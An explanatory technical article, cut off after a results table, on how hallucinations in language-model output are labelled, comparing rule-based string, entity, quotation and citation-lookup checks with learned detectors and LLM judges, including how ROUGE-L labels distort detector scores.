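# Labelling hallucinations with code checks and a learned detector

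## What a hallucination label records, and two ways to produce one

A hallucination is fluent, confident output from a language model that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. To measure how often a model hallucinates, or to stop a bad answer before a reader relies on it, someone must label each response as hallucinated or not. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers usually use software. Some of these programs are ordinary code that compares a response with an external reference, such as a correct answer or a library catalogue. The rest are trained models that score a response using patterns from earlier examples.

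Suppose a model has this sentence to work from: Humphry Davy hired Michael Faraday as his laboratory assistant in 1813. It writes:

> Michael Faraday hired Humphry Davy as his laboratory assistant in 1831 (Harcourt and Bell, "Davy and Faraday at the Bench", *Annals of Chemical Biography*, 1994).

Both men are real. The article, its authors and the journal are inventions.

A short program can check the year. It extracts the date of the hiring from both texts, gets 1831 from one and 1813 from the other, and flags the mismatch. The citation is nearly as easy to check, since the program can search a bibliographic database for the title and find nothing close to it, although an empty search doesn't quite prove that the work doesn't exist. The reversed hiring is harder to detect because every word in the main clause except the year, including both names, also occurs in the source. Checking word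 order doesn't help either, because "Michael Faraday got his job from Humphry Davy" puts the names in the same order as the false sentence and is true. A database of employers and assistants would help only after an earlier step had worked out who the sentence says hired whom, which requires interpreting its meaning.

Dataset builders create errors of this kind on purpose. *InFi-Check* (2026) includes a procedure that reverses a causal or temporal relation between two events. An example in a *HalluVerse25* (2025) prompt replaces "because" with "so", which turns a team that won because it trained hard into one that trained hard because it won. Changing that one word barely affects a measure of shared words.

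### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define a hallucination as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". The "or" joins two tests that can disagree. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write both of them down for question answering. They take an answer $a$ and a set $R$ of reference answers, the short correct answers that a dataset supplies, and treat the answer as a collection of separate claims $c$. With the notation slightly simplified, the two labels are:

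$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a:\ R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a:\ R \models \neg c, \text{ or } c \text{ is verifiable but not true}$$

Each label is 1 (hallucinated) if at least one claim meets the condition after the colon, and 0 otherwise. $R \models c$ means that the reference entails the claim, or gives sufficient evidence for it. $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts the claim. A claim is verifiable if it is specific, like a date, a name or a number. It is true if the annotators judge it correct, using outside sources where the reference is not enough to decide. An answer therefore fails faithfulness if any claim in it lacks support from the reference, but fails factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is both specific and false.

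With the question "What is the capital of France?" and the reference "Paris", the formulas give:

| Answer | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris. | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon. | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, founded in 1887. | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine. | 1 | 0 |

The criteria give different labels to the claim about the Seine. The reference entails that the capital is Paris, but it neither entails nor contradicts the claim about the river. Under faithfulness, that lack of support is enough for a label of 1. Under factual correctness, the claim would also have to be false, and it is true. The reference also neither entails nor contradicts the founding date of 1887, which is false, so a labeller that looks only at the reference can't tell the false addition from the true one.

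Alansari and Luqman call this kind of addition an *extrinsic* hallucination, and a contradiction of the source an *intrinsic* one. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that is not in the reference. They acknowledge that the addition may be accurate. If it is, the second formula gives 0 for an answer they classify as a hallucination.

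A correct reference cannot entail a false claim, so when the reference is correct, every answer that fails factual correctness also fails faithfulness. Someone who wants to check factual correctness but tests for faithfulness instead, even perfectly, can therefore err only by flagging factually correct answers. Strict entailment checks err largely in this way against the human labels of Valjakka and colleagues. This no longer holds when the source is wrong, because a summary that repeats the source's error is faithful but false. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) also allow for this combination in their study of detection benchmarks.

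Neither criterion suits every task. Faithfulness is usually what the user wants from a summary or an answer drawn from retrieved documents, but it is a poor measure of truth for an open question with a one-word reference. Some definitions are narrower. Valjakka and colleagues give "I am not sure" a 0, because it asserts nothing false. The annotation guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detection, go further and count a wrong answer as an error, not a hallucination, if the model expresses uncertainty about it. The formulas have no term for hedging, so they would presumably give "Lyon, though I may be wrong" a 1, while the shared task would not label it a hallucination.

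### Units and types of label

The Davy response as a whole gets a single label, which is 1 under either criterion. A response-level label like this is enough for filtering, but it doesn't distinguish a page with one wrong date from one that is entirely invented. Finer labels apply to individual claims, spans (marked stretches of text) or, in generated programs, lines of code.

Labelling individual claims requires deciding how to separate them, and whether the Davy sentence contains three claims or five changes the share that is false. Labelling spans requires deciding where each one starts and ends, and people disagree about this. Belikova and Rykov examined an English test set in which several annotators had marked errors in the same answers. In 22.3% of the pairs of annotations that differed, one person's marking lay inside the other's. They also show that a single prediction can score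 anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation and its metric use characters, words, entities or sentences. Two span-level scores are therefore hard to compare unless both the unit and the metric match.

Span labels can be converted to response labels, since any marked span makes its response hallucinated, but converting the other way takes a further step to locate the error. Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) add such a step for code in *CoHalLo*. Their system first classifies a program as hallucinated, then ranks its lines by how suspicious they are. They point out that hallucinated code may compile and run normally while its logic fails the requirement, which is one reason a developer would want to know which line is wrong. The top-ranked line was correct about 43% of the time.

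Labels also differ in how much they record about the error. A binary scheme gives Faraday's promotion, the wrong year and the nonexistent article the same label. Under FRANK, a typology of summary errors that Belikova and Rykov describe, the swapped names would probably count as an entity error, the year as a circumstance error and the citation as out-of-article content. RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved text, separates conflict with the source from baseless additions and grades each as evident or subtle. These schemes overlap, but their categories don't match one to one. The types matter when comparing code with trained models because the two methods catch different errors, and a binary total can hide that a method catches every wrong date but no reversed relations.

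### Code checks and learned detectors

A code check is a fixed program that tests a response by explicit rules. It might compare strings, look something up, or analyse or run code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) describes a simple check that reads the import statements in a piece of Python code, looks up each name in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and flags any name that returns "not found". Anyone can trace such a flag back to the rule that raised it. But code checks work only where someone has written a rule and there is something to compare the response with.

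A learned detector is a trained model that scores how likely a response, or part of one, is to be hallucinated. The detector in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's text. Another common form is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to label another model's response. Either kind can in principle detect the reversed hiring, which no string comparison can catch. But its verdict does not rest on a rule that anyone can inspect, and it can be plainly wrong. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026), which compares detection methods on stories written from scientific papers, reports that a judge flagged entities that the source paper explicitly supported.

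The two methods overlap, because many pipelines called "rule-based" include a learned component. In *HalluCiteChecker*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) use ordinary code to decide whether a cited paper exists. The code compares the paper's title, character by character, with the titles in three databases and accepts a similarity of 0.9 or more. But the title must first be extracted from the reference, and citation styles vary so much that they consider naive rule-based extraction insufficient. They instead use a pretrained neural network that tags each token of the reference as author, title, date or one of 15 other fields. If the network cuts a title short, the lookup may well fail and the tool will flag a real paper.

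Such learned parts can change the count substantially. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a survey of citations in scientific manuscripts, used a small language model to discard strings that were not academic references, which lowered the share without a database match to 2.33%. Better title extraction then lowered it to 1.54%, removing about a third of the remaining mismatches with no change to the manuscripts themselves. Checks without learned parts can also flag text wrongly. *Hallucination or Creativity* tried a rule that treats any capitalised word as a possible entity, and the rule flagged "AI" where the source had only the spelled-out form. The paper's alternative was spaCy, a language-processing library with a trained recogniser for the names of people and organisations.

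### When a check cannot decide

A learned detector returns a score for any input, but a code check may not find enough evidence to decide, so it needs three outcomes: flagged, passed and unresolved. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, built a check of this kind for 17,443 citations from four language models. Their program looks for each citation in two scholarly databases and scores the best match from 0 to 1. It labels a citation "existing" if the score is 0.85 or more, and "fabricated" if the score is under 0.60 or there is no candidate at all. It labels the rest "unresolved", including references that it could not parse. Between 36% and 61% of the citations were unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt.

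Other researchers define the categories differently. *RefVerifier* (2026) has a separate outcome for references that no database could be expected to confirm, such as unpublished manuscripts. The pipeline in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) has no middle outcome, and it labelled every citation it could not match as hallucinated (29,028 of 69,557). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, was more cautious and counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no record of it and it contained verifiably fabricated details. Hallucination rates from these studies cannot be compared without explaining these differences in detail.

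### Precision, recall and the other measures

Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of their program's labels by hand. In the table below, "not fabricated" covers the citations the checkers found to exist and the 18 they could not resolve either.

| Program's label | Fabricated (human) | Not fabricated (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 29 | 4 |
| Unresolved | 16 | 19 |
| Existing | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 45 | 55 |

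A positive is an item labelled as a hallucination. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are hallucinations. The program flagged 33 citations, and 29 of them were hallucinations, so its precision is 29/33, or 0.88. *Recall* is the share of hallucinations that it flagged, 29/45, or 0.64. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items that it flagged, 4/55, or 0.07.

Those figures treat an unresolved citation as one that passed. Other treatments of the same 100 citations give very different results:

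| Unresolved citations | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| count as passed | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| count as flagged | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| left out | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Leaving out the hard cases makes recall look perfect, but only because 16 fabricated citations are no longer counted. Such exclusions are fairly common. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, computes its main metrics without the responses in which a model declined to answer. This is sensible, but readers need to know about it to interpret the scores.

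Counting unresolved citations as flagged is equivalent to raising the *threshold*, the match score below which the program flags a citation, except for the unparsed ones. The program now flags every match below 0.85 instead of every match below 0.60, which increases both recall and false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the *AUC*. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound item, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The three labels in the table, taken as a ranking, have an AUC of about 0.89, but even a high AUC doesn't determine where to put the threshold.

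Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are. If only 10 of 1,000 citations were fabricated, a program with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag about 6 of the 10 and about 72 sound ones, and precision would fall from 0.88 to 0.08. Measuring recall requires somebody to search the unflagged items for hallucinations the method missed. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports that people checked 50 spans that a language model had labelled and agreed with 84% of the labels. The paper acknowledges that this check measures only whether the assigned labels are right and does not count hallucinations that the model never marked.

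## Comparing a response with a reference answer or a source text

The simplest code checks compare strings. If a dataset supplies a short correct answer, a program can compare the response with it. If the response should draw on a document, the program can search the document for the names, numbers, dates and quotations in the response. Such programs need almost no compute and give the same label every time, so researchers have used them to label thousands of responses. But some of the labels are wrong, and the errors follow patterns that can distort anything later built on the labels.

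### Matching a reference answer

*Exact match* labels a response as sound if it is identical to the reference answer, and as hallucinated otherwise. This rule would reject "canberra." where the reference is "Canberra", so programs first *normalise* both strings, commonly by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removing extra spaces. Many datasets also list several acceptable answers, such as "USA" and "United States", and a match with any of them is enough.

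Normalisation removes differences in spelling and layout, but not in phrasing. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" isn't identical to "Canberra", so exact match labels it a hallucination. A looser rule accepts any response that contains the reference. This rule correctly accepts the sentence above, but it would also accept "Sydney, which replaced Canberra as the capital". Longer responses are more likely to mention the reference somewhere, even when their answer is wrong.

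*ROUGE-L* gives partial credit. ROUGE is a family of measures for scoring a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. The L stands for longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a response of $m$ words, a reference of $n$ words and a common subsequence of $\ell$ words, the measure is:

$$P = \frac{\ell}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

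$P$ is the share of the response's words that match, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that match. (They are also called precision and recall, but they differ from the precision and recall of a hallucination labeller.) The F-score combines $P$ and $R$. A researcher chooses a threshold, often 0.3, and labels every response with a lower F-score as hallucinated.

The Canberra sentence has six words, the reference has one, and they share one. So $P$ is 1/6, $R$ is 1, and $F$ is 2/7, or 0.29, and the program flags a correct answer. If the reference for a question about a year is "in 1912" and the response is "in 1915", both have two words and they share "in". So $F$ is 2/4, or 0.5, and the wrong answer passes. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because any threshold low enough to pass the Canberra sentence also passes the wrong year.

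The formula shows how general the problem is. If a response contains the whole reference, then $\ell = n$, and the score reaches 0.3 only if the response is at most about 5.7 times as long as the reference. A correct response can therefore have at most five words if the reference has one word, and at most eleven if it has two. With the reference "Canberra", the four-word response "Australia's capital is Canberra" passes, but the six-word response "The capital of Australia is Canberra" fails. A response that copies a reference of two or more words but changes one of them always scores at least 0.5, even if the change makes the answer wrong.

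*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) compared string matching and other automatic labellers with human judgement. Urlana and colleagues needed labels to train a detector on quiz, science and mathematics questions, so they had three expert annotators label 500 responses and then ran the automatic labellers on the same responses. String matching agreed with the human labels 69.4% of the time. Three language models, prompted with the question, the reference and the response, agreed 89.4%, 89.6% and 89.8% of the time. These percentages don't show whether string matching's errors were mostly false alarms or misses. Because of the gap in agreement, Urlana and colleagues labelled their whole training set with one of the language models.

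### How ROUGE labels inflated the scores of detectors

Random labelling errors do less harm than systematic ones, because they affect every detector tested on those labels in much the same way. ROUGE-L's errors depend on response length, so a detector that happens to be sensitive to length can score well by reproducing them. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much this matters.

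They collected answers from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to questions from three datasets: 3,610 from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA (trivia) and 4,150 from SQuAD (a reading-comprehension set, used here without its passages). Each model answered once with no examples in the prompt ("zero-shot") and once with five ("few-shot"). They then ran six detectors that need no labelled training data. *Perplexity* measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. *Length-normalised entropy* measures uncertainty across several sampled answers, and *semantic entropy* does so after grouping the answers by meaning. *EigenScore*, *LogDet* and *eRank* all measure how spread out the model's internal representations are.

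Every answer received two labels, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and one from an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini. The judge was given the question and the reference, and labelled the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, which is debatable and matters in some settings. For example, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when it was given examples.

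To find out which label to trust, three annotators judged 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) The paper gives rates and no counts, but one set of counts, with 70 hallucinations among the 200 answers, reproduces all of them:

| Labeller | Hallucinations flagged | Sound answers flagged | Precision | Recall | Kappa with humans |
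|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| LLM judge | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Both labellers caught nearly all the hallucinations, but ROUGE-L raised more false alarms, flagging more than three quarters of the sound answers. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision and low recall, which contradicts the paper's table and abstract.) These rates overstate the error in ordinary use, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, and one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree.

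The full datasets give a fairer idea of the size of the problem. On NQ-Open without examples in the prompt, Mistral answered 39.0% of the questions correctly by the judge's labels and 7.8% by ROUGE-L's. With examples, the figures were 35.8% and 20.9%. For Llama with examples, the totals were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 28.1%, and on SQuAD ROUGE-L marked more answers correct than the judge did (22.0% against 18.3%). Examples presumably help because they teach the model to answer in a word or two, which ROUGE-L scores well. The zero-shot prompt also asked for brevity, but the models often gave longer answers.

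The next table gives the detectors' AUC under each set of labels, averaged over the three datasets, without examples. In the last row, the detector is simply answer length, and longer answers count as more suspicious.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
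| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Under ROUGE-L labels, answer length outperforms all six detectors for both models, probably because these labels largely reflect length. The judge's labels support this explanation, since the performance of length falls to about 0.64 when they are used. EigenScore and eRank also perform worse under the judge's labels. Their scores correlate strongly with answer length (0.76 to 0.89, depending on the detector and model), while semantic entropy has weaker correlations (0.44 and 0.63) and its performance changes much less. For Llama, eRank looks slightly better than semantic entropy under ROUGE-L labels but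 is clearly worse under the judge's labels, so a researcher using ROUGE-L to choose between them would have picked the wrong one.

Among the six detectors, the largest single fall was perplexity's, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper's abstract gives this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the fall divided by the lower score. Most readers would expect it to be divided by the original score, which gives 31.5%. Some scores rose when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity went from 0.733 to 0.789 and semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832.

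Janiak and colleagues also varied length directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. The AUC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions. Responses of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were right, as expected from the formula, because a 100-word response needs a reference of at least 18 words to pass.

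Length is still somewhat informative, since answers that the judge called incorrect tended to be longer. In the few-shot setting, with the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. EigenScore had 0.747 and 0.694, and semantic entropy had 0.773 and 0.732. The abstract's claim that length can "rival complex detection techniques" is fair for most of the detectors, but semantic entropy did better than length on average for both models. These results depend on the judge's labels, which people checked only for one model's answers to one dataset.

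The paper compares ROUGE with four alternatives, including more sophisticated measures such as BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, and SummaC, which uses a model trained for natural language inference. In the zero-shot setting, ROUGE's ranking of the answers agreed best with the judge, with an AUC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. ROUGE therefore ranks answers better than its labels at a threshold of 0.3 suggest, and much of the labelling error seems to come from applying one threshold to answers of very different lengths. If a project has to use string matching, controlling the format of the answers will probably help more than changing the formula.

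### Searching a source text for names, numbers and dates

A summary or report has no one-line reference answer, so a program has to compare it with the source text. The program usually extracts the details it can recognise and checks whether each occurs in the source. Scoring the overlap between the whole texts would not help, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the source.

Researchers were doing this before today's chatbots existed. In the mid-2010s, people who built systems for turning structured data into sentences measured a *slot error rate*. The input to such a system is a list of slots with values, for example name = The Anchor, food = Thai, price = cheap, area = riverside. A program looks for the values in the generated sentence and computes:

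$$\text{slot error rate} = \frac{\text{missing slots} + \text{added slots}}{\text{slots in the input}}$$

For "The Anchor serves cheap Thai food near the station", the slot error rate is 2/4, because the sentence omits the riverside and adds a station. Only the added station is a hallucination, so the slot error rate isn't a hallucination rate. The same matching can supply one if the program reports additions separately. The method works well because the slots define in advance what the program must look for. Ordinary prose has no slots, so the program must first find the details in both texts.

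Suppose the source reads "revenue rose from $40m to $52m". A program that extracts amounts of money, converts them to a common form and searches for each in the source would give these results:

| Response | Amounts missing from the source | Program's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose to 52 million dollars. | none | sound | sound |
| Revenue rose to $62m. | $62m | hallucinated | hallucinated |
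| Revenue rose by $12m. | $12m | hallucinated | sound |
| Revenue fell from $52m to $40m. | none | sound | hallucinated |

The check wrongly flags the $12m because the source implies that amount without stating it, and it misses the false sentence because every amount in that sentence appears in the source.

The first row depends on normalisation, which takes more work for numbers than for words. *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a study of systems that search documents, has to compare figures that use Indian digit grouping, units such as lakh (a hundred thousand) and crore (ten million), and brackets for negative numbers. It accepts differences of up to 0.5%, so 48,964.89 matches 48,964.9. This tolerance is sensible for money but too loose for years, since 0.5% of 1912 is more than nine years and 1915 would match 1912. A program therefore has to work out what kind of quantity each number represents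 before comparing it.

The dates "3 March 2025" and "2025-03-03" are easy to reconcile, but "03/04/2025" means 4 March or 3 April depending on the country, and "two years later" has to be calculated from another date. The comparison should also accept a response that is less precise than the source, such as one that gives just the year when the source gives a full date, but not one that is more precise, because it has added something.

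Aliases make names hard to check. A program that requires the full name will flag "Curie" where the source has "Marie Curie", and one that accepts a surname alone will not flag a sentence about Pierre Curie when the source mentions only Marie. Flagging a true addition such as the Seine is right if the criterion is faithfulness and wrong if it is factual correctness. Still, a name that is missing from the source is a useful warning sign, and Microsoft uses an entity check as one component of a larger detector.

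Numbers can also match by accident. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a checker that compares the numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the outputs of the agents' experiments. It ignores numbers with only one significant digit because they "match too many unrelated numbers to be informative". It treats checking whether a number appears anywhere in the outputs as a baseline, and also compares contexts. The context is the surrounding 160 characters for a number in a sentence, and the row label, column header and caption for a number in a table. The checker tests whether this context identifies the right output better than chance. This test is meant to catch real numbers that are attached to the wrong result, such as an accuracy of 84.2% that the agent measured on a different dataset.

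To check a calculated figure such as the $12m, a program should work out which calculation the sentence implies and check only that one. This is safer than accepting any number that can be computed from two numbers in the source. A source with 20 figures has 190 pairs, and the sum and difference of each pair would give as many as 380 acceptable values, so a wrong number could more easily match one by accident. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) checks the implied calculation in answers about financial filings. The system splits an answer into claims, sorts them into six types, and for calculated figures reconstructs the formula and recomputes the result. The paper reports that existing detectors, which treat all claims alike, miss 43% of computational errors.

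### Comparing structured claims

To detect the reversed sentence, "revenue fell from $52m to $40m", a program needs a record of which amount belongs to which year. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker for hospital discharge summaries that links values to times in this way. It breaks both the summary and the patient's record into propositions with four fields: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. In that form, the source about revenue becomes two propositions, $40m for the earlier year and $52m for the later one. The reversed response gives $52m for the earlier year, so the conflict is easy to find.

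The checker pairs each proposition in the summary with the most similar one in the record and applies fixed rules to the pair. If the summary gives a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL and the record gives 2.1, the pair fails the numerical rule. Other rules look for words such as "denies" or "ruled out" that appear in only one of the two propositions, for events in the wrong order, and for states that can't occur together, such as "intubated" and "spontaneously breathing on room air".

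Zeba and colleagues call this checker "LLM-free", and its rules are ordinary code, but the steps before them use trained models. One model finds the medical terms, and another turns the propositions into vectors so that the program can measure their similarity. On a manually annotated subset, 91.5% of the propositions were correct in all four fields. Common errors included missing times and values attached to the wrong attribute, which affect the same fields that a reversed claim changes.

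The rules also flag some things that aren't hallucinations. One rule encodes that pneumonia implies antibiotics, so a summary fails if it mentions the patient's pneumonia but leaves out the antibiotics in the record, even if everything in the summary is true and supported by the record. Like the slot error rate, the rules count omissions together with false statements.

On 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. These figures are hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't specify whether a positive is a supported or an unsupported proposition. Two clinicians found 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the records, so most of the propositions were presumably supported. If "supported" were the positive class, a program that marked every proposition as supported would therefore have high precision.

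### Checking quotations

A quotation is the easiest detail to check because it should match the source word for word. The program searches the source for the quoted string and flags the quotation if it finds no match. An exact search also flags many legitimate quotations, and the programs in use differ mainly in how much variation they allow.

*GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, uses a six-level scale to grade how closely a quotation matches the text of the act. The first level requires an identical passage. The second ignores differences in spacing and emphasis, and the third also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation. The fourth accepts a quotation assembled from separate fragments if each fragment occurs word for word in the act. The fifth covers quotations with at least half of their fragments in the act, and the sixth covers everything else.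 *GRACE* excludes any question whose citations fell into either of the last two levels. It includes the fourth level because the model it used often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and skipped the text between them. Lawyers routinely quote statutes this way, but a plain search would have labelled these quotations as fabricated.

However, a check that accepts fragments can pass a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. A model could cut "the tenant is not liable for repairs" to "the tenant is … liable for repairs", and each fragment would still match the source. Approximate matching has the same weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a paper's ideas are new, aligns the words of a quotation with the source, doubles the number of matching tokens, and divides by the combined length of the two texts. This has the same form as the ROUGE-L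 formula. The system accepts a score above 0.6, which leaves room for scanning errors and small slips. But a ten-word quotation that drops a "not" from an eleven-word passage scores 20/21, or 0.95, even though the meaning is reversed. Three wrong words out of ten would still give 0.7.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 current models on such a check. They gave the models 222 questions about clinical guidelines, together with the relevant sections, and told them to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Their program accepts exact matches, matches that differ only in case, symbols or formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Claude Opus 5 passed on 100.0% of its quotations and GPT-5.4 on 97.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, passed on 69.0%, but would have passed on only 44.8% if the program had accepted only exact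 matches.

A claim can be false even when the quotation beside it is genuine. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge to check whether the quotations supported every part of each claim. The judge's kappa with two annotators, both co-authors, was 0.86 and 0.81 on 70 cases. For Claude Opus 5, 98.0% of claims had a genuine quotation, but only 37.1% were fully supported by it. In one example, the model wrote that a patient should be told about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation covered only the aspirin and its dose, not the timing.

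Most of this gap arose because the model quoted too little, not because it hallucinated. When the judge searched the guideline sections that the model had read, it found the missing support for many of the claims, and the supported share rose to 85.1%. For about 13% of the claims, the quotation was genuine but the judge still couldn't find full support. Some of these will be cases where the model strengthened a recommendation or extended it to more patients, since the judge didn't look for further support for those. A program that checked only whether quotations were genuine would have passed all of these claims.

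### Which errors a string comparison can catch

String comparisons catch errors that add something recognisable that the source lacks, such as a name, a digit or a quoted phrase. They miss errors made entirely from the source's own words, such as saying Faraday hired Davy when the source says Davy hired Faraday, dropping a "not", or giving a real figure the wrong label. They also miss errors that contain no name, number or date to look up, such as a summary that calls a failed trial a success. Most false alarms come from correct content in a different form, such as a paraphrase, a calculated figure or a full sentence where the reference has one word.

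A language model can miss errors that a string comparison would catch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can tell that a cited page of a court decision doesn't support the sentence citing it. In the hard examples, the researchers replaced the correct page with another page from the same case. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of these and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the sound citations. The researchers attribute the misses to the model accepting a page on the same topic without checking for the exact proposition. Most of the hard examples contain a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page, so a search for the quoted string would have caught the error. The 92% doesn't show how many sound citations that search would also have flagged.

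*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared a rule-based checker that had access to reference values with an LLM judge that had no tools. On claims about molecular formulas, the checker had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.51, while the judge had a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.86. For every 100 wrong formulas, the checker would find 92 and raise about 88 false alarms, while the judge would find 71 and raise about 12. The checker suits someone who will review every flag and needs to catch as many errors as possible. It also supplies the correct formula from its reference data, which the judge can't do.

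## Looking up the citations in a response

When a model cites papers from memory, there is no source text to search, so a program has to look for each cited work in a bibliographic database. The programs in this section mostly use Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for a publication. Semantic Scholar is a free search service that indexes more than 200 million papers. A lookup can usually settle whether a cited work exists, but checking whether the work supports the sentence that cites it requires reading the work.

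### From a reference to a label

Suppose a response contains this reference, along with the paper's correct DOI:

> Keller, J., and Moreau, P. (2023). "Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT". *Scientific Reports*, 13.

The paper exists, and the title, year and journal are right. But William Walters and Esther Wilder wrote it, and Keller and Moreau are inventions. The program that Zhao and colleagues built would handle the reference in six steps:

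1. It extracts the list of references from the response.
2. It splits each reference into title, authors, venue, year and DOI, using fixed rules. A reference that it can't split stays unresolved.
3. It asks Crossref for the record that belongs to the DOI.
4. It searches both databases for the title and keeps up to five candidates from each.
5. It scores every candidate on how well the fields agree.
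6. It labels the reference according to the best score.

The score is a weighted sum:

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here $t$ is the similarity of the two titles, $a$ is the overlap between the authors' surnames, and $v$ is the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. The year term $y$ is 1 if the years match, 0.5 if they differ by one, and 0 otherwise. The Keller reference scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05, or 0.80. The program labels a reference "existing" if it scores at least 0.85 and "fabricated" if it scores below 0.60, so it labels this one "unresolved".

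An exact title match alone adds 0.60 to the score, so once the search finds a real paper with the same title, the program can't label the reference fabricated, however wrong the other fields are. If the title, year and venue all match, an author overlap of a quarter is enough to reach 0.85, so one real surname among four may get a reference accepted. The program uses the DOI only to find candidates, not to score them, so a reference that is correct except for an invented DOI would pass as existing.

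### Four models under five sets of instructions

Zhao and colleagues used this program to find out how instructions affect the citations that models write from memory. They prepared 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports…", with 24 from each of six subject areas, and gave them to four models that had no search tool. Each model answered every question under five sets of instructions. The baseline asked for a paragraph with five citations. The second set also limited the citations to a range of years. The third asked for a short literature survey with eight citations, and the fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The last combined all of these constraints. The table gives the percentage of citations that the program labelled "existing":

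| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 | 23.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Limited years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Survey | 47.5 | 20.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| All combined | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

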